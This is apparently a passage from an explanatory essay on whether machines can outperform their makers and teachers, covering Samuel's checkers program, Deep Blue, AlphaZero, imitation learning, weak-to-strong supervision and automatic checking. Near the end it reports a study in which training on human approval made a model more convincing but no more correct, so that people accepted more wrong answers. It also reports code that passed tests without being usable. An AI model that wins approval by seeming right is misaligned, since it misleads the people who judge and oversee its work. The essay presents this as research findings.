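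Landgrebe and Smith are right that a program has no guarantee of working in a changing world, but it can work well without one. A driver who learned in Leeds has no guarantee of driving safely in Lagos either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. As strict materialists, they also accept that the brain is a physical system. So at least one physical system can cope with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it, and they have to show that people could not build another.

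Simon (2023), reviewing the book, doubts that people cope as well as the argument requires. Nobody can predict a hurricane exactly, and people's best tools for dealing with one are imperfect computer models. If using such models counts as coping, machines can cope too. Otherwise, people can't cope with hurricanes either, and a machine could match people without coping with them.

Simon also distinguishes copying a particular mind from building another of the same kind. Meteorologists can't say to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes usually do. Copying one person's brain exactly may be impossible for the reasons Landgrebe and Smith give, but a machine could be as intelligent as a person without being such a copy.

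A common reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that people often build things they don't understand. In a mostly admiring review, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Saba (2022) credits this point to the AI pioneer John McCarthy and gives the example of programs that rewrite themselves as they run. No general method can predict what all such programs will do, but ordinary computers run them easily. Engineers also build aircraft without an exact general solution to the equations for turbulent air, using approximations and testing models in wind tunnels.

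A commenter on *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* thinks this reply misses the point, because he reads Landgrebe and Smith as claiming that training data can never represent human intelligence, however well people understand it. That is a serious objection to a machine that learns only from a fixed record of human behaviour, but a weaker one to a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings, as Ashby's chess machine would.

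In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) argues that Landgrebe and Smith rule out only the kinds of mathematical model that people know today. He also denies that a machine needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars with the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't meet that standard, and he thinks the important question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

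Landgrebe and Smith have since said that people could never obtain the equations and starting conditions for the brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, though they don't consider the brain uncomputable in principle. That is a good argument against simulating a brain particle by particle, and even small nervous systems have proved difficult to simulate. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), which otherwise finds the book's conclusions too strong, notes that biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small roundworm and still can't model its behaviour. But aircraft fly without reproducing a bird, and nobody has shown that a machine must reproduce a brain to match its abilities.

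They also predict that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of words or symbols that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because language models cope with the long sentences people type into them, and almost every one of those is new. They presumably mean situations that are new in some deeper way, but no one can test the prediction until they say how new.

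### Room above human level

The physical argument that minds could exceed ours doesn't depend on any measure of intelligence. The table gives rough figures for three of machines' advantages over brains. The warehouse and the data centre are examples, and people have built larger ones of both kinds.

| Quantity | Human brain | Engineered system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to about 120 m/s | about 200,000 km/s (optical fibre) | 1.7 million |
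| Volume | about 1.4 litres | 10,000 m³ (warehouse) | 7 million |
| Power | about 20 W | 100 MW (data centre) | 5 million |

A fast nerve signal would take a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 cm long. Light in an optical fibre travels about 250 km in that time. The parts of an artificial brain could therefore be in different cities and still exchange signals as quickly as the two ends of a human brain.

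None of these ratios measures how much better a machine would think. AISafety.info says a computer could do the same computation in a millionth of the time only if it also had a million times the computing power per second. Running a bad program on more computers produces its answers faster but doesn't improve them.

Physics also allows computation that is more energy-efficient than the brain's. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, pass about 10¹⁵ signals a second, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, nearly seven million times that minimum. The real margin is smaller because a synapse does more than erase one bit, and nobody knows how much more.

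AISafety.info adds that the computing power needed to create an AI could then run huge numbers of copies of it, whereas each new doctor needs many years of education. But copies that share a flaw would all make the same mistake.

Sceptics reply that there must be a limit somewhere. Kelly argues that no physical quantity is infinite, and asks what evidence there is that people aren't already at the maximum. Winikoff (2017), an information scientist, compares intelligence with falling. A skydiver stops accelerating once air resistance balances his weight, and the speed of light and the theory of computation may similarly limit intelligence. But a skydiver falls much faster than anyone can run, so the comparison shows that a limit can exist without giving any reason to put it at the human level.

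A more serious concern is that extra thinking may bring less and less benefit. In the chess example with 60 options per turn, a machine that examines every possibility could look only three or four turns further ahead if it had a million times the computing power. Real chess programs do better by ignoring unpromising moves, but on a problem without such shortcuts, a very fast machine would do little better than a slow one.

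Chollet adds that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky asks why this didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. He also argues that larger brains must have brought increasing benefits, because human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so the benefits must at least have outweighed the extra energy use. But the trend doesn't show what would happen if brains grew beyond their present size, and the size of the birth canal may have stopped the growth before the benefits ran out.

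Kelly's best argument is that thinking is only one part of discovery. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a particle collider, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/k).

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of trials. Making the thinking a thousand times as fast gives S ≈ 1.25, and the drug still takes eight years. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. For the formula to give that figure, thinking would have to take up about 98 per cent of their time, though he also expects them to save time by choosing smaller experiments.

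Such delays limit how quickly a very intelligent machine could change the world, which is different from how intelligent it could be. A machine could know more biology than all biologists combined and still have to wait eight years for the drug trials to finish. The research organisation Epoch AI makes a similar distinction in *the missing half of ai futurism debates*. It finds it quite plausible that AI systems would far surpass today's human experts once they had automated AI research. It is less sure that futuristic technologies would follow within a couple of years, because a shortage of talented workers may not be the main obstacle.

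## Machines that outperform their builders and teachers

Machines surpassed people at board games decades ago, though people still argue about whether machines could surpass them at every kind of thinking. In *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, Shannon (1950) thought that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program. He added that an annoyed designer could easily make the machine play worse, and that the machine's main weakness was that it didn't learn from its mistakes.

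### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers (draughts) program that learned from its mistakes. In 1959 he reported that it could learn to play better than he could after 8 to 10 hours of machine time.

The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, assumed that each side would choose its best move, and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features. Samuel always counted having more pieces as good. If he had reversed that sign, the program would have become better and better at giving its pieces away. He also listed 38 other features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and let it find their signs and weights. It did this by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta:

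1. Alpha scores the position in front of it.
2. At its next turn, it looks several moves ahead and works out a new score from the positions it expects to reach.
3. If the new score is higher, the old one was probably too low, so Alpha gives more weight to the features that counted in its favour and less to those that counted against it. If the new score is lower, it does the opposite.
4. Beta keeps its weights for the whole game. If Alpha wins, Beta copies Alpha's weights. If Alpha collects three losses, the program sets its largest weight to zero, in case it is stuck.

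This works because looking ahead corrects crude evaluations. A formula may give a position the wrong score just before an exchange of pieces and the right score once the exchange is over. Alpha could therefore learn from its own look-ahead, without a better player to teach it.

An earlier version stored positions with their scores. Each stored score came from looking three moves ahead, so when the program reached a stored position three moves into a new search, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. That version learned to play openings like a master but remained poor in the middle of the game.

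Alpha won 16 of its first 28 games against Beta and lost 12. Amateurs who played it during this period called it "tricky but beatable". After Samuel made the learning more stable, Alpha won 18 of another 28 games, lost four and drew six. About halfway through this second series, the program corrected many features that had started with the wrong sign.

These scores compare two versions of one program, so they don't show how well it played against people. Samuel called it better than average, but it still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one when the single king was in a corner where it was hard to catch. It also depended on his list of features, because he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own.

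The program later gained a reputation it did not deserve. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind the checkers program Chinook. Schaeffer notes that Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut championship. Nealey made a losing move in a drawn position. The program then made a move that Samuel praised as a masterstroke, but it gave Nealey another chance to draw, which he missed.

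Nealey won a rematch against Samuel's program by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the two contenders for the world title each played the program four times and won every game. The program beat its builder but not the best players. According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), machines had by then surpassed the best people at checkers, Othello and Scrabble.

### Samuel's dispute with Wiener

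Norbert Wiener used the checkers program to dispute the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He said people who had played against learning machines found originality in the machines' tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy.

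Wiener thought this made the machines dangerous as well as effective. He conceded that people might eventually understand anything they built, but a fast machine could finish its work long before they understood it. A bottle factory set to produce as much as possible might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier.

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He adds that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

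The two men agreed about how well the program played, though this seems a strange reply from someone it had outplayed. Samuel was defending the content version of the ceiling claim. He evidently counted the program's final weights as something he had put in, because his rules had produced them, even though he had not known those weights and many of the starting signs had been wrong. This use of "put in" sets no limit on how well a machine can play, and neither does the claim that every result is implicit in the maker.

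He had better grounds for saying that the program had no purpose of its own, since it would have played to lose if he had reversed one sign. But the same example supports Wiener, because it shows that a machine can become very good at pursuing a goal its maker set by mistake.

Wiener and Samuel never settled the matter. Wiener died in 1964, and in comments on one of his papers, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession". He also said there that computers were a million times as fast as the brain and were taking over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do.

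### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning champion at standard tournament speed, according to the Computer History Museum's *Murray Campbell, Deep Blue Team Member* (1997).

Murray Campbell programmed the part of Deep Blue that judged positions. In Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), he says that he played at expert level, which is below master, and once won the championship of Alberta. The Elo rating system gives an idea of the difference between him and Kasparov. A player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

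E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's. An American expert is rated between 2,000 and 2,199, and Kasparov was rated about 2,800. With a rating of 2,100, Campbell could have expected fewer than two points from 100 games against him.

Deep Blue won mainly by calculation. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report that the machine's 480 chess chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the longer searches of the match. In three minutes it could typically check every sequence of about 12 moves, six by each side, and it followed forcing sequences further.

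It also used a lot of human knowledge of chess. Its formula for judging positions had more than 8,000 features. After an earlier version lost 4–2 to Kasparov in 1996, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next year on the formula. They added features to fix problems they had noticed in those games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team chose Benjamin as a consultant partly because he had beaten a smaller version of the machine 2–0.

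Deep Blue should therefore be compared with Benjamin as well as with its programmers. He was also a much weaker player than Kasparov, so the machine outplayed everyone who worked on it. Its one-point win over Kasparov in six games was weak evidence that it was the better player, but stronger programs have since removed any doubt that machines can beat the best human players.

Campbell recalls that people kept predicting computer ratings would level off, first at about 2,200, then at 2,400 and then at 2,500, and redrew the graph each time a machine passed the predicted level. In 2005 he thought progress was slowing but saw no reason for it to stop soon.

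The victory taught researchers less about intelligence than many had hoped. Ensmenger (2011) argues in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that fast searching won chess tournaments but produced few fundamental insights and distracted researchers from methods with wider uses.

### AlphaZero

Ashby had asked whether a machine could surpass its designer in judgment, without looking more moves ahead. The company DeepMind came much closer to answering this question in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which played Go, and AlphaZero, which also played chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Their programmers gave them the rules but no human games or list of strategic features.

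Each program used a neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable weights. Given a position, the network produced a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeated these steps:

1. The program uses the network to explore promising continuations, which gives it better probabilities, π.
2. It plays against itself, choosing moves according to π, until the game ends with a result z.
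3. It adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
4. The better network then guides better searches.

Apart from a small term that discourages very large weights, the quantity to minimise is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum covers all the legal moves. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20 per cent, but the search favours it and raises this to 60 per cent. The second term then pushes the network's own figure upwards. Samuel's program had also learned by matching its first impression to the result of its look-ahead. But AlphaZero could form its own features, and the actual results of its games helped correct its errors.

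AlphaZero trained for nine hours by playing 44 million games of chess against itself, using thousands of Google's specialised processors. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a chess program already far stronger than any person, and won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without look-ahead, so that it played the move to which it gave the highest probability. It was rated 3,055 on DeepMind's scale. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015 was rated 3,144 using search. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about 37 per cent against that version, which puts it at roughly professional level.

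Self-play can still leave gaps in a program's skill. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program built on similar principles. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It let KataGo surround some of its stones and then captured the surrounding group, a danger that KataGo consistently failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games in 2023. KataGo was far better than Pelrine at ordinary Go, but it had rarely encountered such positions in self-play.

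### Learning by imitation

DeepMind also trained a network of the same kind to predict moves from games between human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of starting training. This raises the question of whether imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce recorded examples, limits the system to the level of its teachers. The question matters for language models, which get much of their ability from predicting text that people wrote.

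A student who perfectly copies one teacher also copies that teacher's mistakes. With several teachers, the mistakes can partly cancel. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

- All three: 0.7³ = 0.343
- Exactly two: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441
- Total: 0.784, or 78.4 per cent

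If three teachers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. A student who learned only to follow the majority would therefore beat every one of them. But if the teachers all learned from the same book and always make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

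Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose all the advisers are wrong on the same 20 per cent of questions, and each is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), but extra advisers now help much less.

| Number of advisers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
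| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 80% |

Voting also lowers accuracy when most advisers are usually wrong. If each of three independent advisers is right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time.

A machine that imitates people can produce the result of such a vote without anyone counting it. A model trained on many players' games learns how often they choose each move in similar positions. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the model favours common moves, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If players choose three moves 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, the model matches those figures at a temperature of 1 and plays the most popular move 99.4 per cent of the time at 0.1.

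In the 2024 study *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on the moves of games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below a chosen limit. They then rated the models in games against a weakened version of the chess engine Stockfish. At a low temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,500 would score about 95 per cent against the strongest player in the first group and 76 per cent against the strongest in the second.

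A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. The researchers attributed this to a lack of variety in its training data. Stronger players make fewer careless mistakes, so voting may have fewer to remove. The successful models reached only an ordinary level, since 1,500 is the rating Lichess gives every new player.

Voting is only one way for a student to surpass his teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Natalie Abreu and colleagues describe two others. The student can learn which teacher to trust on each subject, or combine what different teachers know to answer questions that none of them could. To illustrate the first, suppose one teacher is right 90 per cent of the time in algebra and 50 per cent in geometry, and another has the opposite strengths. If half the questions are on each subject, each teacher is right 70 per cent of the time overall,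 but a student who follows the better teacher in each subject is right 90 per cent of the time.

Shared errors are a practical problem for AI systems that learn from or check one another. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of hundreds of language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing independently among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

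### A weaker teacher

In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model could learn from a teacher that was worse than itself. They had in mind a future in which people must supervise machines more capable than they are. Their experiments had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it answer new questions, some of them wrongly.
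2. They trained a much larger model on the small model's answers.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the comparison copy the student had closed:

(student − teacher) / (comparison copy − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the comparison copy 80, the student has closed 60 per cent of the gap between the teacher and the comparison copy. On a set of 22 language tasks, students usually did better than their teachers. When a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, taught GPT-4, an extra rule that gave more weight to GPT-4's own confident answers raised the share of the gap closed to nearly 80 per cent.

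The method did much worse on other tasks. Students closed only about 10 per cent of the gap when they had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. On chess puzzles, a strong student learned almost nothing extra from a very weak teacher.

GPT-4 had already learned most of what it knew from an enormous amount of human writing, and the small model's answers mainly showed it which task to do. These experiments therefore show that a weak supervisor doesn't necessarily cap a strong student, but not that a student can surpass everyone whose work it learned from. The researchers also warned that a future model might imitate human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 imitated the small model's, because its training data would be full of human mistakes.

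Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that students gain more from weak teachers whose knowledge differs from their own. They also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so this advantage may shrink.

### Tasks with cheap, reliable checks

Since 2025, researchers have made some of the largest gains by combining imitation with automatic tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that had first learned from text. DeepSeek then gave it mathematics and programming problems and rewarded it mainly for correct answers, without showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek used the most common answer from 64 attempts at each question.

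Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained this way did better with one attempt per problem, but that the original models often solved more problems when given many attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.3 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 500. Training may therefore have made the models more likely to find solutions that they could already find with enough attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia reported the same year that longer training let a model solve some problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts.

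Machines could surpass people under either result. Someone who solves every problem on the first attempt is a better mathematician than someone who solves each problem once in 100 attempts and can't tell which attempt was right.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, used automatic testing to improve on published human results. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, a test scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. This is much like Ashby's chess machine, except that a model trained on human work makes far better suggestions than a random source. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Google DeepMind said that on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution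 in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the technology outlet QbitAI. The model then solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved.

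The score shows a range that very few individuals could match, because the problems come from many areas of research. It does not show that Astra surpassed the mathematicians who wrote the problems in their own fields, since they already had the answers. The checks were also imperfect, even in mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the correction addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

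Checking whether a result is correct can also be much easier than checking whether it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that the model had found solutions other people had already published, which he had not known about. The literature search was still useful.

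### Tasks without such checks

When no automatic test exists, developers often train models on human approval, which can reward a model for seeming right. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people with limited time judge a model's answers from before and after such training. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems.

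Automatic tests can also miss much of what matters. In August 2025 the research organisation METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from earlier that year, attempt 18 real tasks from large software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but none of the work METR inspected was ready to use without changes. Common faults included missing documentation and too few new tests. Newer models are much better programmers, but a project may still not accept their code even if it passes the tests.

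Research is harder still to check, because a researcher must decide which experiments are worth doing and what their results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents, using the model Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

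Two projects are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. The judges had worked on the same questions, so they may have favoured their own approach. Like the examiner with the faulty answer key, they could also have rejected work that was better than their own.
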